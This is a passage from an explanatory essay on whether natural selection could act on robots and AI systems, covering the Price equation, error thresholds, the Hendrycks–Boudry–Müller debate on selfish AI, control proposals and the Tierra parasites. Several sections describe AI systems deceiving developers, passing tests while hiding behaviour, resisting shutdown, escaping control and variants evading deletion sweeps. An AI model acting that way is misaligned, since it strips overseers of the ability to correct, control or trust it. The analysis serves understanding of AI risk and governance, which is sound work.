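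Owners can oppose the trait through the transmission term. Suppose they find 2 per cent of the new hoarding copies in each generation and reset them to normal. At a share of 50 per cent, selection still adds 2.4 percentage points, but resetting removes 1.0, so the share rises to only 51.3 per cent. If they reset 5 per cent, hoarding spreads from rarity until it reaches 45 per cent of the population. If they reset more than about 9.1 per cent, it cannot spread at all, because a hoarder's 1.1 copies then include, on average, fewer than one that still hoards. Owners therefore don't need to catch every hoarder, but the share they must catch in each generation depends on the trait's advantage. If hoarders made twice as many copies as other robots, owners would have to reset half of the new hoarding copies.

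### Yudkowsky's objection

The technologist Perry Metzger predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely, because limited resources and competitors that pass on their characteristics always produce selection pressure. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the important question is how much pressure there is. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), he used the Price equation to argue that things can copy themselves and compete without noticeably evolving.

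Companies are one of Yudkowsky's examples. They compete, die and occasionally spin off new companies, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. If companies no longer resemble their great-great-grandparents, selection can accumulate over four generations at most, because the effects of earlier selection have been lost. Cells copy DNA with about one error per hundred million letters. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage therefore has time to spread, which takes 768 generations by Yudkowsky's figure, and a second gene that depends on the first can then spread too. Complex organs arise through long series of such steps. A single round of bankruptcies removes some bad companies but does not produce comparable complexity.

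Self-copying machines of molecular size have the opposite problem. They could copy their instructions accurately through thousands of generations, which would leave almost no variation. Yudkowsky points out that encrypting the plans, as the Foresight Institute recommends, would remove most of what remained. Assembly faults might still be copied, as when a robot arm missing one carbon atom builds another arm missing the same atom. He supposes that such a fault shortens the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. Even with unlimited materials, the faulty machines would need over 3,000 years to double their numbers relative to the rest.

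The machines would run out of materials long before 3,000 years had passed. Earth has roughly 10^50 atoms. A machine of a billion atoms that doubles in number every 1,000 seconds would use up all of them after about 136 doublings, in less than two days. After that, new machines could appear only if old ones died and freed their materials, and durable machines might hardly ever die. Yudkowsky thought that less than one more generation might pass between the day such machines used up the Earth and the death of the Sun.

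Yudkowsky ends with a list of seven conditions. There must be things that replicate, with substantial variation both in their characteristics and in their reproduction. The correlation between the two must persist, characteristics must pass accurately down long lines of descent, and a large part of the population must be newly born at frequent intervals. This must continue through many rounds. These conditions are much stricter than Lewontin's because he was asking what selection needs to produce complex adaptations, whereas Lewontin's are enough for a population to change at all.

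The difference matters because a simple change can be dangerous. One reader of the post objected that if tiny self-copying machines had a circuit to switch off reproduction, a single mutation that broke it could start unlimited growth. That would take only one step of selection, not a complex adaptation. If the circuit depends on 1,000 characters of instructions, any error in them disables it, and copying is as accurate as it is for DNA, then one new machine in 100,000 has a broken circuit. A population of a million would contain about ten. Encryption is a good defence against this particular danger, because the error would ruin the entire plan as well as the circuit.

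Another reader doubted that anyone would keep the encryption. A machine that has to decode its plan every time it builds something does extra work that its rivals avoid, and it cannot adapt to new conditions or parasites, so designers might leave the encryption out. But protected machines would be extraordinarily unlikely to lose it by themselves, because a copying error would have to remove it cleanly. A third reader asked why a simple checksum, a short number calculated from the plan that reveals errors, would not be enough. The reply was that an error in the checking routine could leave a machine that works but no longer checks, while an error in the decoding routine would leave the machine unable to read its plan at all.

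A self-programming machine could protect its own design in similar ways. Suppose it keeps three copies of a plan a billion characters long, and each stored character has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Each copy then contains about 1,000 errors. If the machine compares the copies and accepts whatever at least two agree on, an error survives only where two copies are wrong in the same place. That happens at about three characters in a trillion, so only about one offspring in 330 inherits any error. Such a machine might well aim to build successors that share its goals, which would give it a reason to protect its design this way. Moravec's rarely altered "constitution" would be an obvious part to protect.

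Accurate copying prevents new variants, but it also preserves existing ones. In the hoarding example, the hoarders took over even though every copy was perfect. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for machines that all descend from one protected design. If several companies or countries build self-reproducing robots to different designs, accurate copying keeps the designs distinct, and selection can favor some over others until one has displaced the rest and no variation is left.

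The shortage of generations also limits software less than hardware. A robot that needs a year to build another produces a hundred generations in a century. That is enough for one simple trait with a 10 per cent advantage to spread, but random mutation would be very unlikely to produce a new organ in that time. A program can copy itself in minutes, and deleting old copies frees memory for new ones. One of Yudkowsky's readers therefore worried more about evolution in the software of such machines than in their hardware.

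### Design instead of mutation

Moravec and Joy expected robots to redesign their successors on purpose, so variation would not have to come from chance errors. A redesign could change a thousand features at once, guided by calculation or experiment. Godfrey-Smith holds that natural selection can act on such variation too, although selection then explains less of the result than it does when variation is random.

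Yudkowsky had made a similar point about companies, using bits to measure information. Selecting one design out of eight takes three bits, since three yes-or-no choices are enough to identify it. A complicated business plan may take thousands of bits to specify. Human intelligence supplies nearly all of them, and whether the company later goes bankrupt adds a handful. The same would be true of a robot designed by an intelligent machine. We would explain its motor by what the designer knew about motors, not by the elimination of robots with worse ones.

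Redesign also lets robots inherit what their parents learned. A robot that discovers a better way to grip a tool can write the improvement into its offspring's program. Biologists associate the inheritance of acquired traits with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Animals mostly cannot pass on such traits, so a blacksmith's children are not born with strong arms. According to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry count such inheritance among the ways evolving AI would differ from life.

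Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) tested the effect in simulated robots whose bodies and controllers both evolved and which also improved their controllers by learning. Offspring inherited the learned improvements in one version but not in the other. Newborn robots did better when they inherited the improvements, because their controllers suited their bodies more closely. The researchers set the task and the rule for choosing parents, so the results concern the speed of improvement under breeder selection.

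Hinton and Nowlan showed in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* that learning can speed up evolution even if nobody inherits what was learned. If a robot's gripper works only when ten switches are all in the right position, one in 1,024 random designs works. A robot with nine correct switches is as useless as one with none, so selection cannot favour near misses. But if robots can flip switches and try again during their lives, a robot born with nine correct switches soon finds the tenth. It leaves more offspring than a robot born with three, so later generations tend to be born with more switches correct.

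In the Price equation, inherited improvements appear in the transmission term. Suppose that every robot at a site learns to use 5 per cent less energy and passes this on to its offspring, and that all of them leave the same number of copies. The covariance is zero, so there is no natural selection, yet average energy use falls by 5 per cent in one generation. In the extreme case, an update sent to all robots at once could take a trait from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in an afternoon, where selection needed 96 generations, and could remove it just as fast.

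Deliberate redesign is therefore a good reply to the claim that machines would change too slowly, but it weakens the assumption that natural selection would direct the change. Designers have their own goals, which may not include making more copies. If machines do the designing, much depends on their goals, and selection would act mainly on those goals, as Moravec expected it to act on constitutions. This would again take many generations, unless some machines reproduced much more than others.

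### The error threshold

Copying can also be too inaccurate for natural selection. The chemist Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster worked out the limit in the 1970s while studying the origin of life. *Viral quasispecies* (Domingo and Perales, 2019) describes this limit, called the error threshold, as the highest mutation rate at which the best sequence can stay dominant in the population.

The simplest version takes a few lines to derive. Let a plan have L characters, and let u be the chance of an error in each character when a machine copies it. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Let the best plan produce s times as many copies as any plan with an error, and ignore the rare errors that repair earlier ones. The best plan holds its own only if s times the chance of a perfect copy is greater than 1, or in other words if

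L < ln(s)/u.

The hoarding robots' 10 per cent advantage makes s 1.1, so at least 90.9 per cent of copies must be perfect. The same limit applied to the owners, because losing the trait in 9.1 per cent of copies has the same effect on selection whether the cause is resetting or mistakes. If the plan is a million characters long, the machine can make no more than about one error per ten million characters.

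Above the threshold, selection still favours the best plan in each generation, but errors destroy it faster than selection can multiply it. The population then loses its best sequence and drifts among the possible sequences with no lasting improvement, according to *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*, a paper on Eigen's model. Real limits are somewhat less severe than the formula implies, because it counts every error as harmful and many do no damage.

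According to *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, an error rate of 1 per cent, which is optimistic for the first self-copying molecules, allows a sequence of at most about 100 units. This worried researchers on the origin of life because 100 units are too few to hold the instructions for a good proofreading system, and without proofreading the sequence cannot get longer. Viruses that store their genes in RNA are closer to the threshold than most organisms. Domingo and Perales report an error rate of about one in 10,000 for the virus Qβ, and say that proofreading makes coronavirus copying about fifteen times more accurate. Some proposed antiviral treatments would raise the error rate until the virus dies out.

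Robots would not face the difficulty of those first molecules, because engineers could give them error correction from the start. Ordinary digital copying is easily accurate enough for very long plans. Redesign would be less reliable, because a machine that rewrites its successor's program might break something that worked. If such mistakes cancel a 10 per cent advantage in more than about one successor in eleven, selection will not preserve that advantage. Testing new programs and discarding the faulty ones before building anything would lower this rate, much as proofreading does in a virus.

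Cumulative evolution needs enough new variation to produce improvements and accurate enough copying to keep them. Machines that copy their plans exactly and revise them carefully could have both, although most of the improvement would then come from their designers.

### Selection without reproduction

Everything above assumes that the machines reproduce. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, argue that natural selection doesn't require reproduction. In their simulations, the surroundings produce two types of unit, A and B, and no unit produces another. Each A leaves a lasting mark on its surroundings that makes further A's more likely. The program wipes out every unit at regular intervals, so only the marks carry over.

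In the first runs, the surroundings initially produced B's at twice the rate of A's, but only A's left marks. With unlimited resources, A's made up 83 per cent of the population after two extinctions. In other runs, B's lasted twice as long as A's and both types left marks, but the A's marks were twice as effective. Neither type took over. The last runs used a grid of 100 sites, only one of which produced A's at first, and each unit had a 1 per cent chance of escaping to a neighbouring site at an extinction. Again only A's left marks, and they dominated the grid after 20 extinctions and had almost completely replaced the B's after 35.

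Papale and colleagues replace inheritance with what they call memory, which is some stability in the make-up of the population, whatever its cause. Reproduction is one source of memory, and lasting changes to the surroundings are another. Their simulations give fair support to the idea that differences between types can alter their shares of a population without parents or offspring. But the simulations include no new mutations, so they cannot show that complex adaptations would accumulate in this way, and Papale and colleagues leave this to future models. They keep variation and selection and drop only reproduction, so their result differs from an earlier claim that adaptation can accumulate without variation or selection. *Tautology explains evolution without variation and selection* rejected that claim after rebuilding the model with more realistic assumptions.

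If they are right, natural selection among robots could begin before robots can build other robots. A factory might make two kinds of delivery robot, one of which leaves behind charging points that only its own kind can use. Customers in those streets would order more of that kind, and its share would rise, even though no robot had ever built another and all of today's robots may be scrapped within five years. Machines could then come under selection for how they change their surroundings long before they reach the closure that the lunar factory needed. But people would still run the factory and place the orders, and could stop doing either.

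## Arguments over what selection would make of machines

Selection among machines would threaten people only if it favoured traits such as taking resources or resisting control. Moravec saw some reason for hope, because trustworthy machines would find partners more easily than cheats would. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was far more pessimistic. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition among companies and armies already exposes AI systems to such selection. His paper began a dispute that reached the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in 2026.

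### Competition as natural selection

Hendrycks illustrates the process with companies that use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Careful companies tell their agents not to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. That agent can do everything the others can and also break the law when that is profitable, so it earns more and rivals adopt agents like it. Meanwhile, managers check the agents less and less because checking costs money and months go by without a mistake. Eventually the agents have bank accounts and can hire and fire, even if nobody wanted this overall result.

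By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends to. An AI that takes over a job and leaves the worker unemployed is selfish in this sense. This broad definition makes the argument easier to win than its title suggests, because by the same standard the power loom was selfish towards weavers. The dangerous traits are narrower: deceiving supervisors, preventing a shutdown and gathering power. He concedes that selfishness in his sense doesn't always lead to them. For example, an agent that hoards everything may leave fewer successors than one that uses its resources to make other agents.

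His argument about self-preservation is more specific. A company may be able to switch off one agent easily but depend on another so heavily in its daily operations that removing it would stop the business. The second agent is more likely to be running in five years, even if it has no desire to survive. Old banking software persists for much the same reason.

Hendrycks also has an answer to Moravec's hope. Cooperation that rests on repayment or reputation lasts only while each side has something to offer, and people seldom bother to cooperate with ravens. Very capable AIs could trade with each other and leave people out. Kinship would not help either. Biologists expect a tendency to help relatives to spread if

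rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between an AI and a human r is practically zero, and no benefit is large enough. Moravec's argument may therefore make machines decent to one another, but it covers people only as long as they have something to sell or money to spend.

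### Domestication

Hendrycks anticipated the objection that people choose which AI systems to copy and, like breeders, can choose gentle ones. He wrote in an appendix that a developer under competitive pressure chooses whatever keeps the company in business, and that a developer who selects against selfish traits may lose to one who doesn't. He therefore regarded most industrial AI development as natural selection that works through people's choices.

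In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that this erases the most important distinction, between blind selection, where nobody chooses, and selection by breeders. Dogs satisfy Lewontin's three conditions just as wolves do, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed dogs that attacked humans or kept them from breeding. They say Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

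Boudry and Friederich make the difference precise using Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects on success, how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics, and whether individuals inherit only from their parents. To these they add the extent to which intelligent agents direct the process. Wild animals are close to the Darwinian extreme on most of these dimensions. AI development is far from it, because engineers make large, deliberate changes, companies borrow from each other's models, and people decide which models to release. Boudry and Friederich consider this last point the most important. Even if all the variation were random, people would still get docile systems by keeping only the docile ones.

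They argue less convincingly that natural selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements across many lines of descent. But bacteria also pick up genes from unrelated bacteria, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that antibiotic resistance spreads this way. Selection then acts on the gene or piece of code instead of the whole organism or system. If AI systems exchange code freely, it is hard to say which system is winning, but a harmful piece of code could spread faster than it would by inheritance alone.

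Boudry and Friederich define domestication as human control of reproduction, which comes in degrees. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself in the wild. They warn that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. An army might breed AI systems for lethality, as some people have bred dogs for viciousness, while keeping complete control over their reproduction.

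Hendrycks expects competition to push breeders towards ruthless systems. He points out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could inspect, whereas nobody fully understands the neural networks that replaced such programs. This is good evidence that developers gave up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that the systems became more selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation grew safer while airlines competed, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

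They admit that AI can go wrong in many more ways than an aircraft or a reactor, and that engineers understand it less. Plane crashes also differ in that the public hears about them within hours and the victims are the airline's own customers. If an AI agent quietly cheats people other than its owner, the owner has little reason to replace it. Competition could therefore favour safe systems where customers suffer from failures and can see them, but ruthless systems where the harm falls on others or goes unnoticed.

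### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the argument in PNAS in April 2026. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels is an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist known for his work on major transitions in evolution. They agree with Boudry and Friederich that it matters who controls reproduction, and they distinguish "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios. In ecosystem scenarios, according to the abstract in The Living Library, selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. The parasites that appeared in the computer world Tierra are an example.

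But they do not find domestication reassuring. Breeding sheep for more wool does not make them harder to keep in a field, but AI developers select for intelligence, the trait that lets people control sheep. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, adds that domestication made animals easier to control over thousands of years, whereas breeding AI systems for intelligence would make them more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

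In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the long version of a commentary that PNAS published in July, Boudry responds with the example of chess programs. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now easily beat every grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. Boudry concludes that a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence. Someone would have to program it, or it would have to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

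The Price equation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let x be a model's capability and y its obedience, each measured from the average and scaled to a variance of 1. Let w = 1 + ax + by be its relative number of successors, where a and b are the weights that developers give to capability and obedience. If copying is faithful, average obedience changes in each generation by

aρ + b,

where ρ is the correlation between capability and obedience. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.1. If capability and obedience are unrelated, ρ is zero and obedience rises by 0.1 per generation. If ρ is −0.3, it still rises, by 0.04. If ρ is −0.7, obedience falls by 0.04, although the developers are selecting for it.

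Boudry's example of chess programs suggests a correlation near zero. In their reply, Müller and colleagues refer to a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, which implies a negative correlation, but they don't estimate it. The chess record is weak evidence about more general systems. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, and that companies have strong incentives to build systems that do. But breeders can offset even a strongly negative correlation by raising b, if they care enough about obedience and can measure it accurately.

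Intelligence might also lead to self-preservation without any selection for it. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has resources. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of Boudry's essay, objects that the argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. If the argument is sound, however, it gives a reason why machines could become more capable without staying obedient, and assumption 4 could come true with little natural selection.

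### What the breeder cannot see

Müller and colleagues argued in their reply that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour without understanding what produces it. Rare failures are then easy to miss. If a model did something catastrophic once in every million uses, a hundred thousand tests would have about a 90% chance of missing it, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand catastrophes.

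In *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to the reply, Boudry accepts the point but finds nothing new in it. Dog breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes. He and Friederich had already mentioned the potato, which breeders sometimes made poisonous by accident. These examples show that people can direct selection without fully understanding what they breed. They are less reassuring about safety, because a poisonous potato, unlike a machine that reproduces itself, spreads to other farms only if somebody plants it there.

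Breeders can also reward the wrong thing. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris that received a steak for pulling a child from the Seine in 1908. It rescued more children and got more steaks, until people found that it was pushing the children in. Its owners controlled the reward completely, and a breeder who judged dogs by the number of rescues would have bred from this one.

Deception would make measurement even harder. In their April paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry said that AI systems already deceive competently and can retain hidden triggers after ordinary safety procedures. Boudry replied that language models write deceptive text because people do, and that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones for many generations, but developers who notice deception retrain the model. Müller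 and colleagues answered that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives a system leverage over people, which it could use to gain the ability to reproduce.

Boudry then questioned whether this is deception. A moth's false markings help spread its genes by fooling predators, but fooling people does not affect whether a language model is copied. He quoted an essay in which Eric Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems struggling to survive. Drexler adds that one AI system may consist of dozens of models that run briefly when needed, with no lasting entity that could have an interest in surviving.

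Drexler and Boudry are right that such systems have no evolutionary history of looking after themselves. But selection acts on behaviour whatever its origin, and it doesn't require intent, which a moth also lacks. If a model imitates an honest employee well enough to pass a test, developers will copy it just as they would copy an honest model, so its future copies depend on the deception. Boudry and Friederich objected that a system must already be selfish before it has a reason to hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain where selfishness comes from. This is a fair objection if selection must build everything from nothing, but it has less force if training on human writing has already supplied the behaviour by accident.

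Retraining selects against deception, as Boudry says, but only against the deception that developers detect. Several thousand candidate models might include 100 that deceive crudely and 10 that deceive subtly. If tests catch 95 per cent of the crude ones and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, 5 crude and 8 subtle ones remain. Deception is then much rarer, but most of what is left is the kind that the tests usually miss.

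### Many independent breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry complained that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads them can copy and change the model cheaply. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform then selects models that hold users' attention, and a criminal selects models that are good at breaking into computers. They considered selection by such different parties closer to ecology than to animal husbandry.

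Boudry replied that selection by a thousand breeders is still breeding. Countless farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without any central plan. Because they wanted different things, they bred dogs in many directions, and he argued that a similar variety of AI breeders would make it less likely that all AI systems turn selfish. If criminals breed harmful programs, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive.

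Boudry is right about the category, and the distinction matters in practice because the police can arrest a criminal breeder. But the scenario of 2000 doesn't require all AI systems to become alike. One line that reproduces without control could be enough, and more breeders mean more chances for somebody to release one. If 1,000 groups each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing one in a given year, the chance that at least one group does is about 63 per cent.

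### If machines escape control

Everyone in the dispute agrees that uncontrolled reproduction would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich write that AI systems which competed for survival over many generations might strive for dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. Boudry finds it plausible that some will eventually go feral, through accident or malice, but he doubts that present methods are bringing this close or that it would be the end of the world.

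Control might make matters worse. Antibiotics promote resistant bacteria, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any attempt to control evolving AI will select for the ability to evade it, unless the control is completely effective. Suppose a million copies of an escaped program are running. Each makes two copies in a day and then stops, and a daily sweep deletes 99 per cent of the new copies. The numbers fall to 20,000, then 400, then 8, and by the fourth day the program has probably disappeared. But if ten of the original million belong to a variant that the sweep finds only 40 per cent of the time, each leaves on average 1.2 surviving copies. After four days there are about 21 copies of the variant and almost nothing else, and after two months there are more than half a million.

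As with the hoarding robots, control doesn't have to be perfect. Smallpox disappeared although vaccinators never reached everybody, and at two copies a day, the sweep wipes out any variant whose copies it finds more than half the time. Speed also matters. If no evasive copies exist at first, and one new copy in ten million is evasive by chance, the program makes only about two million copies before it dies out, so the chance that an evasive copy ever appears is roughly one in five. With a billion copies at the start, an evasive copy would be almost certain to appear.

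Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eliminate but expects an arms race that neither side wins for good. His main precedent is the computer virus. Hackers gain an advantage with each new virus, defenders catch up, and decades of this have produced nothing truly catastrophic. However, Boudry and Friederich's own paper lists most computer viruses as things that reproduce without any source of variation. Some scramble their own code, but human programmers have made nearly all the improvements. The precedent therefore shows that defenders can keep up with those programmers, but it provides little evidence about programs that evolve by themselves.

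Boudry also points out that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. But a parasite depends on its host, and a robot species that no longer needed people would be a competitor. Boudry acknowledges in a footnote that humans drove several large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene, but replies that those animals were not intelligent, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI on the human side.

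Feral machines would inherit traits from the machines that people designed. One reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that humans bred. Docile AI systems that went feral might likewise stay fairly docile for a while, though how long would depend on the trait. Thousands of generations may be a reasonable guess for how long a complex drive to dominate would take to evolve, but a single change could make a program ignore a command to delete itself.

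Boudry and Friederich add that feral machines would not necessarily evolve by blind selection. Intelligent machines might plan their own evolution, as Moravec and Joy expected. This possibility weakens the evolutionary argument that machines would become selfish, but it is no reason to think their goals would suit people.

The HUN-REN announcement goes furthest, arguing that because AI systems and humanity share resources, an efficient self-reproducing system will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. It adds that the system need not be very intelligent, since the rabies virus has no brain yet manipulates mammals. *Robot Evolution*, an article on the ethics of evolving physical robots, likewise warns that robots with the intelligence of animals could do serious harm if they were numerous and cooperated as ants do.

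"Sooner or later" holds only if growth continues. A program that copies itself across the internet needs chips and electricity, and as long as people make the chips, it has very low closure. It could do harm by taking computing time from hospitals and banks, but it could not keep doubling until it competed for farmland. It would need factories that can also reproduce, or people willing to keep building computers for it.

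### Precaution and timing

Müller and colleagues' most general argument in the reply is for precaution. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Some experts think that AI could cause society to collapse, so Müller and colleagues want policy to be based on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

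Boudry answered that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear energy prolonged the use of coal and other fossil fuels, whose pollution killed people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. He accepted precaution against truly catastrophic and irreversible risks, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who is otherwise a critic of the precautionary principle.

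This disagreement over whether to plan for the worst case matters a great deal for proposals to stop AI development altogether, because stopping would mean giving up large benefits. It matters less for a ban on releasing self-reproducing agents, which Boudry supports and which would sacrifice very little by comparison.

They also disagree about how near the danger is. The April paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a line that had evolved in wild animals for an immense time, while people have bred AI systems from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that scientists knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and that stricter rules could have constrained them. Boudry doubted that anybody had known all the routes.

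The reply supports its claim of urgency with tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do so. Both this evidence and Boudry's can be correct, because the tests concern the ability to reproduce and his evidence concerns the absence of evolved selfishness. A system bred entirely by people may acquire the means to escape before selection in the wild has changed it. Its escape would be the first step towards ecosystem selection, and the danger would depend at first on the traits people had bred into it.

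### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

Both sides treat humans and machines as separate populations. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that the two may come to depend on each other so closely that selection acts on the combination. In earlier major transitions of this kind, separate microbes merged to form the complex cells of animals and plants, and single cells gave rise to bodies. The parts lost most of their independence and came to reproduce together.

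Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines through implants, but an implant that is lost when its owner dies would not create a new evolutionary unit. For that, the combined human and machine must have offspring that inherit both parts. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposed a simple way to do this, in which parents copy the contents of their AI devices to devices that their children inherit. He thought such a transition could be achieved in the near future.

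Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, separates three routes:

- AI systems that never reproduce but persist through constant updating could change the conditions under which humans evolve. Present language models broadly fit this description. No combined unit has offspring here.
- AI systems that copy themselves and evolve could form lasting partnerships with people.
- Parents could pass AI on to children as part of their development, so that each human–AI pair has descendants of its own kind.

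He also describes how a lineage can produce something that harms it. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, cancer cells have escaped from the animal in which they arose and now spread from host to host, evolving as parasites. But in experiments with microbes, mutants that exploited a simple group sometimes later helped the group to reproduce.

If children take a company's newest model instead of inheriting their parents' copy of an AI, families do not differ in any lasting way, and selection has nothing to act on. Selection through inheritance would also be slow. A trait with a 10 per cent advantage needs 96 generations to take over, which is almost 2,900 years at 30 years per human generation. Companies replace their models within months, and machines that reproduced by themselves could evolve a very long way in 2,900 years.

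A merger would not necessarily be good for people either. A press release on the science news service idw points out that many of the great transitions involved a loss of autonomy, and says the outcome for humans and AI will depend more on societies and institutions than on the technology. The merged unit also need not be a single mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) argues that a human and an AI that evolved together would need further organisation before they thought as one.

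### Proposals to control reproduction

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to restrict the copying of AI systems, to treat model variants as genetic material, and to change selection pressures so that deception is no longer an advantage. Above all, according to the HUN-REN announcement, the reproduction of AI systems must stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete". This is hard to reconcile with their own observation that anyone can copy published models. An authority cannot recall a file from thousands of private computers, but it could restrict future publication or monitor the large data centres where a program would have to run to multiply quickly.

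Rana and Singh argued in July 2026 that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem selection until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Existing rules focus on matters such as a system's purpose, capability and security, and do not identify when it becomes a population of lasting, changeable agents. Besides the five-part check of whether a system can evolve, Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records showing which instructions, memories, tools and modified weights went into each version.

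They would also make release conditional. An agent could not rent computers or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would run in an isolated environment with independent logging of risky actions. It would also have to pass shutdown tests, set in advance, under unfamiliar conditions. These are sensible rules for breeders, but most are prohibitions rather than measurements. A suitable measure would be the average number of unauthorised working copies that each such copy produces, similar to the average number of new cases per case that epidemiologists use. The population shrinks if this number is below one and grows if it is above one, as the evasive variant did in the example of the daily sweep.

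Signatures and records bind only developers who comply, and a feral program would keep no breeding records. Hendrycks and Boudry start from opposing positions but arrive at similar remedies for such programs. Hendrycks considers coalitions of AI systems that restrain selfish ones, and Boudry expects that "docile and fully domesticated AIs" will have to hunt down the feral ones. The domesticated AIs would need to be at least as capable as the feral ones, so people would have to breed for intelligence without losing control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that people can do this.

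## Experiments with evolving computer programs

Since about 1990, researchers have studied natural selection in computer programs that copy themselves. The programs run inside a simulated computer, their copies contain errors, and there is too little memory or processor time for all of them. In most of these experiments no one chooses which programs survive, so the selection is more like that in an ecosystem than the selection in any breeding programme is.

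### Parasites in Tierra

Ray (1991), a biologist, described one of the first such worlds, Tierra, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Tierra's memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program, the ancestor, which only copied itself. Programs took turns to run, a few instructions at a time. Once the memory was 80 per cent full, a routine called the "reaper" began deleting programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Memory and processor time were therefore scarce. Offspring inherited the parent's instructions, with one bit wrong for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one copy of the ancestor in 12 to 31 contained a copying error.

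Programs too short to copy themselves appeared within a few million steps. Ray traced one kind to a single mutated bit. The ancestor measures its length by searching for markers at its beginning and end. The mutation turned a marker in the middle of the program into an end marker, so the mutant measured its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring of that length, which lacked the copying routine. Programs in Tierra can run their neighbours' instructions but cannot overwrite them, and the short programs used the copying routines of nearby complete programs. They reproduced faster than their hosts because they had less to copy.

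Ray called programs that used their neighbours' copying routines parasites, though they harmed their hosts only by competing for space and processor time. When hosts became rare, the parasites could no longer find a copying routine and died off, and the hosts recovered. In other runs, 79-instruction programs that resisted the 45-instruction parasite spread until a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. Later programs took control of a parasite's processor when it ran their copying routine and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. Some of their descendants could reproduce only beside similar neighbours. Cheats of 27 instructions then spread by sitting between two such neighbours and capturing the processor as it passed from one to the other.

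None of these programs had a goal or any representation of its rivals. The first parasite arose from a copying error that happened to help it reproduce, which is good evidence that exploiting others requires neither intelligence nor intent. Tierra therefore lends some support to assumption 4, that selection favours taking resources. But Ray decided that programs could run each other's code. If he had protected the code from use as well as from overwriting, the 45-instruction program could not have reproduced.

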